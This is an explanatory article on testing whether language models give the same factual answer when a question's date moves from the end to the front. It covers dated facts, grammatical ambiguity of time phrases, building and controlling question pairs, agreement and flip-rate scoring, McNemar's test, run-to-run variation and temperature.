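# Whether language models give the same answer when the date in a question moves: measuring temporal consistency

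## Dated facts and how a language model answers questions about them

A language model is a program that continues text, and people often use one to answer factual questions. Many facts, such as who runs a country or which club a footballer plays for, hold only for a while. Temporal consistency means giving the same answer about the same time, however the question words that time. The simplest test changes only the position of the date. "Bernardo Corradi played for which team in 2006?" is a *date-last question*, and "In 2006, Bernardo Corradi played for which team?" is the *date-first question* with the same meaning. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that answered Fiorentina to the date-last question but gave no answer to the date-first question.

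They tried three more rewordings. With "17 years ago" in place of the year, the model answered Inter Milan, and with no date it answered the Italian national team. When they asked when Corradi had played for Fiorentina, the model replied that he never had.

That last reply is true. Corradi, an Italian forward, began 2006 on loan at Parma, and Manchester City bought him that July. He never played for Fiorentina in his senior career. The original question therefore had two defensible answers, and the model gave neither. When the date moved, the model went from a false answer to no answer.

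### What makes a fact dated

Research on how models recall facts usually splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris, where the first two determine the third. For some facts, the object also depends on the date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives the example "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which has no single completion without a year. The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

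A *dated fact* therefore also needs a start date and an end date. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, write it as (*s*, *r*, *o*, *a*, *b*), meaning that subject *s* stands in relation *r* to object *o* from date *a* to date *b*. Their example is (Barack Obama, president, USA, 20 January 2009, 20 January 2017). The span from *a* to *b* is the *validity period*. The *time reference* is the part of a question that specifies the time, such as "in 2011" or "five years ago".

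A time reference normally picks out a span too, since "in 2011" covers 365 days. Call that span τ. Ammar Khodja and colleagues sort dates by how τ overlaps the validity period:

- τ is **correct** if it lies wholly inside the period: τ ⊆ [*a*, *b*].
- τ is **incorrect** if it lies wholly outside: τ ∩ [*a*, *b*] = ∅.
- τ is **transitional** if part of it lies inside and part outside.

For Obama's presidency, 2011 is correct, 1998 is incorrect, and 2009 and 2017 are transitional, because George W. Bush was still president for the first days of 2009 and Donald Trump took over in January 2017. The label depends on how precisely the question states the date. January 2009 is transitional, but March 2009 is correct and 5 January 2009 is incorrect.

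Transitional dates complicate testing because more than one answer can be right, as with Corradi in 2006. Ammar Khodja and colleagues leave these dates out of their scores, and Niwa and colleagues keep only the years for which their data list a single right object. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, keep years with overlapping periods and accept any object that was correct in that year. Accepting several answers is a fair way to grade each answer, but it is less suitable for checking whether two answers match, since a model could give different names and be marked correct both times.

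The object of a dated fact can itself be a date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of a question about which year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for, as of 2019. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because the organisers later postponed the Games and the training text also covers the postponement. The time reference, 2019, specifies which version of the plan the question is about, and the model has to recall the year of the Games.

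### From question to answer

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a list of numbers for each token and revises these lists through a series of layers. From the last token's list, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, a step called *next-token prediction*. The program picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so it produces an answer like "Manchester City" one token at a time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Whatever the model has retained about Corradi is stored in those parameters, not in a separate table of football transfers.

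Attention is the step in each layer that carries information from one token to another. Most language models use *causal attention*, in which each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

A date can affect the model's computation only from its own position onward. If 2020 replaces 2010 in the question "Cristiano Ronaldo played for which team in 2010?", the text before the year stays the same, so every number the model computes at "Cristiano Ronaldo" stays the same too. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", a prompt that Niwa and colleagues use, the year comes before the name, so changing it can change the numbers at the name. In either order, the computation at the last token can use the whole prompt, including the date. The order changes how early in the computation the date can affect the handling of the name. Only experiments can settle whether that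 matters for the answer.

In a *closed-book* test, the model gets only the question, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. The alternative is to also give it text to answer from, such as a page found by a search engine. Wallat and colleagues use only closed-book tests because, they argue, supplied text turns recall into reading comprehension, which language models are already quite good at. The harder task is then finding the right page, which can be difficult for obscure history. A product with search may therefore behave quite differently from the same model in a closed-book test.

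### Accuracy, agreement and date sensitivity

*Accuracy* means that the answer is right. *Agreement* is the share of question pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both wordings, whether or not that answer is right. A *flip* is a pair for which the answer changes although the meaning does not. *Date sensitivity* is whether the model's answer changes when a new date changes the question's meaning and its true answer.

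A model can do well on one of these three measures and poorly on another, so they should not be treated as a single measure of how well it handles dates. The table below gives invented answers to the question of which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for, asked about two years in both orders.

| | "… in 2012?" | "In 2012, …?" | "… in 2019?" | "In 2019, …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Real Madrid | Real Madrid | Juventus | Juventus |
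| An accurate first answer, nothing more | Real Madrid | Manchester United | Real Madrid | Manchester United |
| Agreement only | Manchester United | Manchester United | Manchester United | Manchester United |
| Date sensitivity only | Juventus | Sporting CP | Real Madrid | Manchester United |

The first invented model answers the first question correctly, and a test that contained only that question would give it full marks. But its answer changes when the word order changes, and stays the same when the year changes. The next model never changes its answer, which is always wrong. The last model changes its answer with the year in both word orders, so it clearly uses the date somehow, but every answer is wrong and the two word orders never produce the same answer for the same year.

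Real models produce the stuck pattern too. Wallat and colleagues describe how Mistral-7B correctly answers Nawaz Sharif when asked who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but incorrectly gives the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They suspect the name dominates because it is popular. A model stuck on one name like this would answer consistently and correctly if the 1992 question were only reworded, so detecting the problem requires changing the year.

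A model's answers can also change more often than the facts do. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested more than ten models, including GPT-5, on clinical guidelines that medical societies had revised. They report that answers often fluctuated irregularly from year to year, with no coherent switch from the old recommendation to the new one. Such a model would score well on a metric that only counted changed answers. The definition of date sensitivity therefore has to require that the true answer changes. Ronaldo was at Real Madrid in both 2011 and 2012, for example, so a different answer for each year would be an error.

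The three properties are not fully independent. If every question has exactly one right answer and a model gets them all right, in both orders and for every year, then it must also agree with itself and follow the date. Agreement and date sensitivity therefore add information only where accuracy is imperfect, which for dated facts has been nearly everywhere. This link fails for transitional dates, when a question can have more than one right answer. A model that answered Parma to one version of the Corradi question and Manchester City to the other would be right both times but would still have flipped.

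Wrong answers also differ in kind, which a single accuracy figure does not show. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that name a past holder of a position from answers that name somebody found nowhere in the timeline. The distinction fits Corradi's case quite well. Inter Milan was his club in 2002, so that answer looks like a true fact attached to the wrong time, whereas Fiorentina was never his club. A model that handled dates better might avoid the first kind of error, but it is hard to see how that would prevent the second.

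### Paraphrase tests and dated probes

Interest in agreement grew out of a debate around 2020 over whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. A database returns the same record however a user phrases the request. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models did the same. They assembled ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, in which the patterns for each relation paraphrase one another. A model should complete "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" with the same network. To make the task easier, they limited the possible answers to the objects that occur with each relation.

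Elazar and colleagues stated that consistency does not require correct answers, and they measured the two separately. A baseline that always gives the most common object for a relation is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent model they tested, was right on 48.1% of the original prompts and gave matching answers on 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It got only 29.5% of facts right under every wording. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it gave Amsterdam (correct), Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the phrasing. For the maker of Yahoo! Messenger, it gave the same wrong answer, Microsoft, under all three phrasings.

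Accuracy and agreement tended to rise together in these results, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. BERT-large's agreement was 65.2% on facts it got right under at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right. Agreement is therefore some evidence of whether a model knows a fact, though 48.1% is high for facts the model never got right.

One of their comparisons comes close to moving a date. BERT-large changed its answer about a fifth of the time between patterns that shared their wording and grammatical structure and differed only in things like word order and tense. The result is old and concerns a different kind of model. BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, so causal attention plays no part.

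ParaRel also had no dates. Elazar and colleagues sensibly restricted the consistency score to relations with a single right object, but one of their relations, "works for", may have a single right object only at a given moment. Dhingra and colleagues addressed this dependence on time. They were concerned that training text mixes periods without labeling them. Some articles have LeBron James playing for the Cavaliers and others for the Lakers, and a model trained on both may have low confidence in either, an effect they called averaging.

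TempLAMA measures this with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering 11 years, built from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The queries use nine relations, such as the team a player plays for, and subjects for which the answer changed over time. Each relation has a fill-in sentence, with a separate query for every year in which a fact held. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" should get Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. A T5 model, another fill-in-the-blank design, scored 28.2 on TempLAMA after further training on news articles with a label such as "year: 2018" in front of the text, and 26.6 after the same training without the label. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one, out of 100. The gain is small, and both scores are low.

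In that experiment, the date was always a label in front of the sentence. Niwa and colleagues ran TempLAMA on four newer open models in 2026, again with the year first, using the template "In [year], [subject] [relation]". This setup can reveal a good deal about date sensitivity, but it can't show whether a model's answer changes when the date moves to the end, because it never puts the date there. Wallat and colleagues tested both positions on six models from 2023 and 2024 and found slightly higher accuracy with the date in front.

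## When two placements of a date ask the same question

Wallat and colleagues made their question pairs by taking questions that end in a year, such as "… in 2019?", and moving the year to the front. They say the rewrite should make no difference to humans, and they did not use human annotators to check. They are surely right about "Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1992?", but the rule is based only on a question's last words, and moving those words changes the meaning of some English questions.

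A flip counts against a model only if at least one of its two answers must be wrong. To see when that holds, write *A*(*q*) for the set of answers that are right under some reasonable reading of question *q*. Suppose that

*A*(date-last) = *A*(date-first) = {*a*}

so that both versions have the same single right answer. Two different answers then can't both be right, and the flip exposes an error before anyone has looked up *a*. The condition can fail because the two versions have different sets of right answers, or because they share a set with several members. There is also a condition about the cause of the flip: nothing except the position of the date may change, or the flip could come from something else.

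Two questions with the same correct answers can still differ in emphasis. *Sentence-initial time adverbials in English*, a study of real texts, finds that writers put time phrases first to set a scene or to link a sentence to the text around it. A question that starts with the date may therefore sound as if it continues a story about that year. This is a difference in style, so the model's answer should not change.

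### What the date applies to

In "Who predicted the crash in 2006?", the year may date the prediction or the crash. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) describes this as a classic parsing problem, in which a prepositional phrase can modify either the verb phrase or the noun phrase, and the grammar often permits both when the context doesn't show which is meant. The paper's experiments concern "with" phrases, but "in 2006" raises the same problem.

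Moving the year to the front removes the ambiguity. *Time Noun Phrases*, a page from the formal English grammar XTAG, lists the places where a time phrase can attach: to the right of a noun phrase, to either side of a verb phrase, or to the left of a whole sentence. It does not list the left of a noun phrase, so the year in "In 2006, who predicted the crash?" can only be the date of the prediction.

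So anyone who ever foresaw a crash that happened in 2006 is a right answer to the date-last question, but not necessarily to the date-first question. A model could name one of these people for the date-last question and, for the date-first question, Nouriel Roubini, the economist who warned in September 2006 of a coming housing bust. Both answers could be right, so the flip would not be evidence about the model's consistency.

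This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. In the Pakistan question, the year can also attach to a noun phrase ("the prime minister of Pakistan in 1992") or to the verb, but the answer is Nawaz Sharif either way. The answer can change when the noun names something with its own date, such as a crash, an election or a film, and that date can differ from the date of the verb.

A question can also have no date-first version because the year is part of a noun phrase. In "Who ratified the treaty signed in 1994?", the year dates the signing. A rule that moves any final year to the front would produce "In 1994, who ratified the treaty signed?", which is ungrammatical. Dropping "signed" gives "In 1994, who ratified the treaty?", which is a question about ratifications in that year. The two questions could easily have different answers. Governments signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994,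 for example, but it took effect only in April 1998.

### Time phrases that change meaning at the front

Even a time phrase that clearly applies to the verb can lose a meaning when it moves to the front of the sentence. Hitzeman (2005), in *Text Type and the Position of a Temporal Adverbial within the Sentence*, compares "Mary has lived in Amsterdam for three years" with "For three years Mary has lived in Amsterdam". In the first sentence, the three years may run up to the present or lie anywhere in the past, but in the second they must run up to the present. Similarly, "John will live in Brooklyn in the summer" can mean the coming summer or some summer or other, while "In the summer John will live in Brooklyn" can only mean the coming one.

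She also counted "for" phrases of this ambiguous kind in the *Financial Times* and three novels. None of the 28 at the front of a sentence had the vaguer meaning, but about one in seven of those at the end did. The sample is small, but the result fits her claim.

On Hitzeman's account, this ambiguity mostly doesn't affect years. It requires a phrase that can refer either to one particular time or to any time of a certain kind, as "the summer" can. A full date refers to one point on the timeline in every context. By the same reasoning, "in 2006" always refers to one year, so moving it within a question doesn't change the meaning, though moving "in June" or "on Sunday" may.

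"Since" is an exception, because moving it can change a sentence's meaning even with a fixed year. "John has lived in Boston since 1984" can mean that he has lived there the whole time or that he lived there at some point after 1984. Hitzeman argues that only the whole-time meaning survives when "since 1984" comes first. Her examples are statements, though, and some readers may find that a question such as "Since 1984, who has lived in Boston?" still allows both meanings. That seems reason enough to keep "since" out of a test.

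Whether the two placements ask the same question also depends on the verb's tense. Klein, in *The present perfect puzzle*, points out that "John had left at six" can mean either that John left at six or that he was already gone by then. He notes that when "at six" comes first, it can hardly be read as the time of leaving. "Who had left the cabinet in 2006?" therefore covers ministers who resigned that year and ministers who had gone earlier, while "In 2006, who had left the cabinet?" is much more likely to mean those already gone. The simple past, "Who left the cabinet in 2006?", avoids the problem.

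### Two right answers, or only one ever

"Who was US president in 2009?" means the same whether the date comes first or last, but 2009 is a transitional year, split between George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Both are right answers, even though Obama held office for 346 days of it, because English doesn't require a state to fill the whole period. Klein (2014), in *Is aspect time-relational?*, observes that a sentence placing someone here "last spring" can be true even if the person was here for only part of the spring. Switching between the two names is therefore not a mistake.

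Some transitional years are worse, such as 1993, when four people served as prime minister of Pakistan. Sharif held the post for all of 1992, but "Who led Pakistan in 1992?" still has two answers because "led" also fits the president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan. A test question should therefore name the office.

The date can also be redundant. The answer to "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon in 1969?" is Neil Armstrong whether the year is at the start, at the end or removed. The pair meets the conditions, so a model that changes its answer when the year moves has made a real error. But agreement is almost no evidence of how the model handles time, since it could ignore the year and still give the same answer.

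This may be a common weakness in test sets. When Wallat and colleagues deleted the years from their questions, the six models still gave right answers to more than half of the questions they had answered correctly with the year. Some of those years may still have been needed, since a model may have picked the most common of several possible answers, as Wallat and colleagues suggest. Questions with redundant years are still worth keeping as a separate group. If models flip on them as often as on questions whose answers change over time, the models probably have trouble with the rewording rather than with finding the right period.

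### Building the pairs

A procedure that respects these conditions could run as follows.

1. Choose facts whose answer changes over time, and collect the start and end date of every answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only facts with both dates and a validity period of more than three years, which ensured that each had some complete years to ask about. They also removed facts that held during two separate periods, so that every date outside the one period would be wrong. A test of date position can keep such facts if it has the full list of holders.

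2. Write one stem, such as "who was the prime minister of Pakistan", and let a rule attach the date at either end. Only the capital letters and a comma then differ between the versions. If a language model writes the questions instead, they need more checking. Ammar Khodja and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from their facts and found 64 that used the subject of the fact as the answer instead of the object.

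3. Have people check that the versions are equivalent. It is better to ask them what happened in the stated year, and which answers they would accept, than whether two sentences mean the same. Different people should see each order, because somebody who has just read the date-first version may not notice a second reading of the date-last one.

4. Drop transitional dates, or mark them and report them separately with all their right answers. A narrower date, such as March 2009, can sometimes rescue the question. Dropping these years has a cost: Ammar Khodja and colleagues suspect that training text mentions a fact more often with the years in which it began or ended, so the remaining years may be harder than average.

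5. Keep everything else the same, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's question. Put each version in a fresh conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Wallat and colleagues point out that their models received a system prompt and an instruction to answer before each question, so even a date-first question did not put the year at the very start of the input.

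People are most likely to be tempted to cut corners on the human check, but there is good precedent for doing it properly. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) describes two datasets in which people spelled out what a question left open. For AmbigQA, they wrote down each interpretation of an ambiguous question and its answer, and for the time-related part of SituatedQA, they recorded the period in which an answer was valid. Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked a random 50 of their questions by hand and found one faulty. That is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out a fault rate of one in ten, which could matter if genuine flips are rare.

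Automatic checks have performed poorly so far. In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024) labelled 8,162 questions by hand according to whether the answer depends on an unstated time, as it does for "Who coaches the Carolina Panthers?" but not for "Who bought Soap Opera Digest in 1989?" They then tried to reproduce the labels by adding phrases such as "as of 2001" to each question and calling the question ambiguous if a model gave different answers for different years.

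The best version of this method reached an F1 score of about 0.70. F1 combines the share of ambiguous questions that a method catches with the share of its flagged questions that are actually ambiguous. Since 3,879 of the questions were ambiguous, a program that called every question ambiguous would score 0.64. When asked directly and given no examples, GPT-4 called almost every question ambiguous. It caught 99.8% of the ambiguous questions, but fewer than half of the questions it flagged were ambiguous.

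Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better. A newer model could help find suspicious pairs. But comparing answers across years is a bad way to decide what a question means in a study of unstable answers, because an answer that changes for no good reason would make a clear question look ambiguous. Piryani and colleagues also studied questions with a missing date, so their results provide little evidence of whether a model can tell what a stated date modifies.

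### Controls

Even if the pairs are sound, a model may change its answer on some of them for reasons other than the date's position. Three control comparisons can test for those reasons. All three are built here from one question whose correct answer is Lionel Jospin.

| What changes | One version | Other version | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the date (the main test) | Who was prime minister in France in 2000? | In 2000, who was prime minister in France? | |
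| Nothing | Who was prime minister in France in 2000? | Who was prime minister in France in 2000? | Answers vary from run to run anyway |
| Position of the place | Who was prime minister in France in 2000? | In France, who was prime minister in 2000? | Moving any phrase to the front upsets the answer |
| Position of a separate date line | "Year: 2000" on the line above "Who was prime minister in France?" | The same line below the question | The changes to the sentence itself upset the answer |

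Asking the identical question twice is the easiest control and probably the most important. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so some answers will change even when the question doesn't. If answers change as often when the question is repeated as when the date is moved, there is no evidence that the date's position matters. The repeats need the same settings as the main test, and both placements of the date need repeating, since a model may answer one less consistently than the other.

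The place control separates a problem with dates from a general sensitivity to word order. It works best on the same facts, as in the table, because a separate set of questions about France might be easier. The control is imperfect because moving "in France" also changes when the model receives important information. The country identifies the office, just as the year identifies the holder. Equal numbers of flips would suggest that the problem is not specific to dates, while fewer flips for the place would suggest that it is, without explaining why.

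Wallat and colleagues found a small gain from putting the date first. Because they report single runs and none of their eight tests moves a phrase other than a date, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from chance and how much from moving a phrase of any kind.

Putting the date on its own line keeps the wording of the question exactly the same, whereas moving the date to the front in the main test adds a comma, removes a capital letter and changes the words next to the date. Answers that still flip when the line moves from above the question to below it are therefore better evidence that the order in which the model receives the year and the question matters. The fair comparison is between these two positions, because a labelled date is an unusual format and may raise or lower accuracy by itself. A question can also remain ambiguous when the date has its own line. "Year: 2006" above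 "Who predicted the crash?" could date the crash or the prediction, so this control needs the same carefully chosen facts as the main test.

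## Scoring agreement between two answers

A model's answers to a date-last question and its date-first version can match or differ, and each answer can be right or wrong. If every question has only one right answer, there are five possible outcomes. The table below gives the counts for an invented test of 100 pairs.

| Date-last answer | Date-first answer | Symbol | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *a* | 30 |
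| Right | Wrong | *b* | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | *c* | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | *d* | 22 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | *e* | 30 |

All the basic scores come from these five counts and the number of pairs, *N*.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, date-last | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | 38% |
| Accuracy, date-first | (*a* + *c*) / *N* | 40% |
| Difference in accuracy | (*c* − *b*) / *N* | 2 points |
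| Agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 52% |
| Flip rate | (*b* + *c* + *e*) / *N* | 48% |
| Share right in both orders | *a* / *N* | 30% |
| Retention, starting from date-last | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 79% |

*Retention* is the share of answers correct in one order that are also correct in the other. It depends on the starting order. From date-first to date-last, it is 30/40, or 75%. Wallat and colleagues report this kind of overlap for questions in which they replaced the year with a phrase like "17 years ago". For the position of the date, they published only the two accuracies, which give *a* + *b* and *a* + *c* but not *a* itself, so readers cannot calculate retention or agreement.

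In 22 of the 52 matching pairs, the model makes the same mistake twice. Such pairs can make up most of a weak model's agreement score. Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, asked models to complete paraphrased sentences about sequences, such as which album Linkin Park released right before *Meteora*. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gave identical answers to 65% of the paraphrase pairs but scored under 4% for accuracy. It scored 1.5% on a stricter measure that gave credit only when the answers to all the paraphrases were identical.

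Studies with more than two wordings need a rule for combining the answers, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose a model gives the same answer to three of four wordings. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) counts a question as fluctuating if any answer changes, so this one counts in full. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) instead uses the probability that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer:

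*P* = Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*V*(*V* − 1)]

Here *V* is the number of wordings and *n*ₖ is the number that got answer *k*. The result for this question is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 50%. With only two wordings, both rules depend only on whether the answers match. More wordings give a model more chances to change its answer, so it would be unfair to compare a flip rate for date pairs with the finding in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) that 15–30% of multiple-choice questions got at least two different answers across paraphrases.

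### What near-equal accuracy can hide

The difference in accuracy depends only on *c* − *b*, so gains and losses cancel, and pairs with two different wrong answers don't affect it. Accuracies of 38% and 40% are therefore compatible with almost any flip rate. On 100 questions, agreement would be 98% if the model got the same 38 right in both orders, got two more right date-first, and repeated its wrong answer on the other 60. Agreement would be zero if the model got no question right in both orders and gave two different wrong answers to each of the 22 it never got right.

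Accuracy does set some limits on the flip rate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives two for multiple-choice questions with reordered options, and both carry over to date pairs. First, the flip rate must be at least the difference between the two accuracies. Second, it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every flip includes at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 97% of the time in each order can flip on at most 6% of pairs. The invented model's error rates add up to more than 100%, so they set no upper limit.

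In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks for 13 models and found many changes that overall accuracy didn't show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings. Yet its grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade on 13.9% of the questions. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions in another benchmark, where its accuracy didn't change at all.

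These figures probably understate how often the answers changed. Faghih and colleagues graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the grades, so two different wrong names counted as a match. The same method would find 18 changes in the invented test and miss the other 30.

### McNemar's test

With accuracies of 38% and 40%, the date-first order might be slightly better or just lucky. The standard check for paired answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that the model got right in exactly one order:

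χ² = (*c* − *b*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (10 − 8)² / 18 = 0.22

If the order made no difference to accuracy, each of these 18 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split of 10 to 8 would be quite ordinary. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the test statistic would have to exceed 3.84, which would take a split of at least 14 to 4.

When few pairs fall on either side, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer. For the invented test, the exact *p*-value is 0.81, compared with 0.64 from the formula above. The choice of method doesn't change the conclusion here, but it can when *p* is near the threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions in which the formula gives *p* = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054. Subtracting 1 from the difference between the two counts before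 squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does, brings the formula closer to the exact result.

A small number of pairs can be enough to detect a difference if the split is lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example with 20 problems, where only the first method is right on eight and only the second is right on one. The exact *p*-value for that split is about 0.04.

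A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the order has no effect on accuracy. The test may simply be too small. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

*N*\* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the difference in accuracy, and σ² is the variance of the difference between the two grades in a pair. For the invented test, δ is 0.02 and σ² is (*b* + *c*)/*N* − δ², or about 0.18, so *N*\* is about 3,500. That is more than the 3,000 questions that Wallat and colleagues used for date position.

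McNemar's test also doesn't measure how many answers flipped. A split of 9 to 9 and a split of 45 to 45 both give zero, though the second model is far less stable. The test doesn't account for the chance that a rerun would give different answers either. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) adds repeated runs because, as it points out, the test treats each outcome as fixed.

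### Subtracting ordinary variation

A model can change its answer even when the question stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 had to reject 18 flawed problems. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. This was the least stable of the eight sets of problems in the retest, and on most of the others nearly every verdict stayed the same.

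Ok and colleagues gave three closed models multiple-choice questions, then compared their answers when the questions were repeated with the options in the same order and with the options reordered.

| Model | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, new order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 4.2 points |

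Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed. Without the repeats, its 21% would have looked like a large effect of order, though most of it was ordinary variation. The comparison also has to use the same number of answers on both sides. Ok and colleagues tried four orders, and GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once across them on 34% of the questions. Subtracting the 16.8% found in the repeats from that figure would be wrong, because four answers have more chances to differ than two.

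For date pairs, let *D*(last, first) be the share of pairs whose answers differ between the two orders. Let *D*(last, last) and *D*(first, first) be the shares that differ when the model gets the same version twice. The excess due to order is

excess = *D*(last, first) − ½[*D*(last, last) + *D*(first, first)]

The reason for averaging the two baselines is easiest to see for a single question. Suppose the model gives answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ when the date is last and *q*ₖ when it is first. Two independent answers to the date-last version then differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², two answers to the date-first version with probability 1 − Σ*q*ₖ², and one answer to each with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. Putting these into the formula gives

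excess = ½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

Subtracting the average of the two baselines gives zero when the order has no effect on the probabilities, and a positive number otherwise. Subtracting only one baseline can give a negative number even when the order has an effect. Suppose a model always answers Real Madrid when the date is last, but answers Real Madrid 70% of the time and Juventus 30% when it is first. The answers differ between orders 30% of the time. The date-last baseline is 0% and the date-first baseline is 42%, so subtracting only the first gives an excess of 30 points, and subtracting only the second gives −12. Subtracting their average gives 9.

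If the invented model changed its answer on 20% of repeated date-last questions and 24% of repeated date-first questions, its flip rate of 48% would exceed the average of those two rates by 26 points. The order could have caused this excess by moving the probabilities moderately on many questions or completely on a few, so the excess isn't the share of questions affected. An estimate from a real test can come out slightly negative by chance, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it needs an error range. Ok and colleagues got theirs by recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the questions.

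### How temperature affects flips

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the program chooses each token. At temperature 0, the program should always pick the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Lowering the temperature usually reduces ordinary variation but also changes how a flip should be interpreted.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and moving the date reverses them. At temperature 0, this small change flips the answer every time, so the excess for that question is 100 points. Sampling from those probabilities instead gives an excess of only 0.04 points. Now suppose moving the date lowers the leading answer's probability from 95% to 55%. At temperature 0 the excess is zero because the same answer still leads, but sampling gives an excess of 16 points. Temperature 0 is therefore best for testing whether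 the most likely answer changes, and sampling is better for measuring how far the probabilities move.

Many flips seem to involve near-ties. In the open models that Ok and colleagues tested, answers changed with the order of the options mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove all ordinary variation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran identical tests 20 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and accuracy still varied. One cause is that a service processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the calculations. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the remaining variation affects the few items where two options are nearly tied, whereas sampling can change any answer that the model gives a probability below 1. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic settings, so their results may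 still include some flips that would have occurred without any paraphrase.

Some models don't allow temperature 0. *M-GATE* mentions reasoning models that reject it, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so the study repeated the runs instead. A fixed seed can make one run reproducible, but it doesn't replace repeated runs, because the two versions of a question are different inputs and chance can still affect them differently.

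Repeats also make it easier to detect a difference in accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between repeated answers from the variation due to the choice of questions. Wang estimates that, on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison of two typical models could detect a difference of about 8 points from single answers and 2–4 points after averaging repeated answers. The same logic should apply to two orders of one question, but averaging can't correct for a narrow or unrepresentative set of questions.

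### Deciding whether two answers match

Flip rates also depend on how a program compares answers. "Manchester City" and "He was at Man City" are the same answer in different words. Wallat and colleagues graded answers against a correct reference in several general ways, including these three:

- **String containment** looks for the reference answer in the model's text. It misses "Man City" and would accept "He never played for Manchester City".
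- **BEM** is a BERT model that learned from human judgments to predict whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, given the question.
- **OpenEval** gives another language model the question, the reference and the answer, and has it decide whether the answer is suitable. Wallat and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL for this.

They also graded 100 of Gemma 2's answers by hand. OpenEval gave the same grade on 99, containment on 89 and BEM on 87. BEM's 13% error rate is much larger than a 2-point difference between orders, and the errors may not fall equally on both orders. The size of their position effect depended heavily on the grading method. Putting the date in front raised accuracy by 16–43% according to BEM, but by only 0.6–4.8% according to OpenEval.

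OpenEval did worse when the model had to say which of two events came first. On a sample of 50, it matched the hand grades only half the time, while containment matched them every time.

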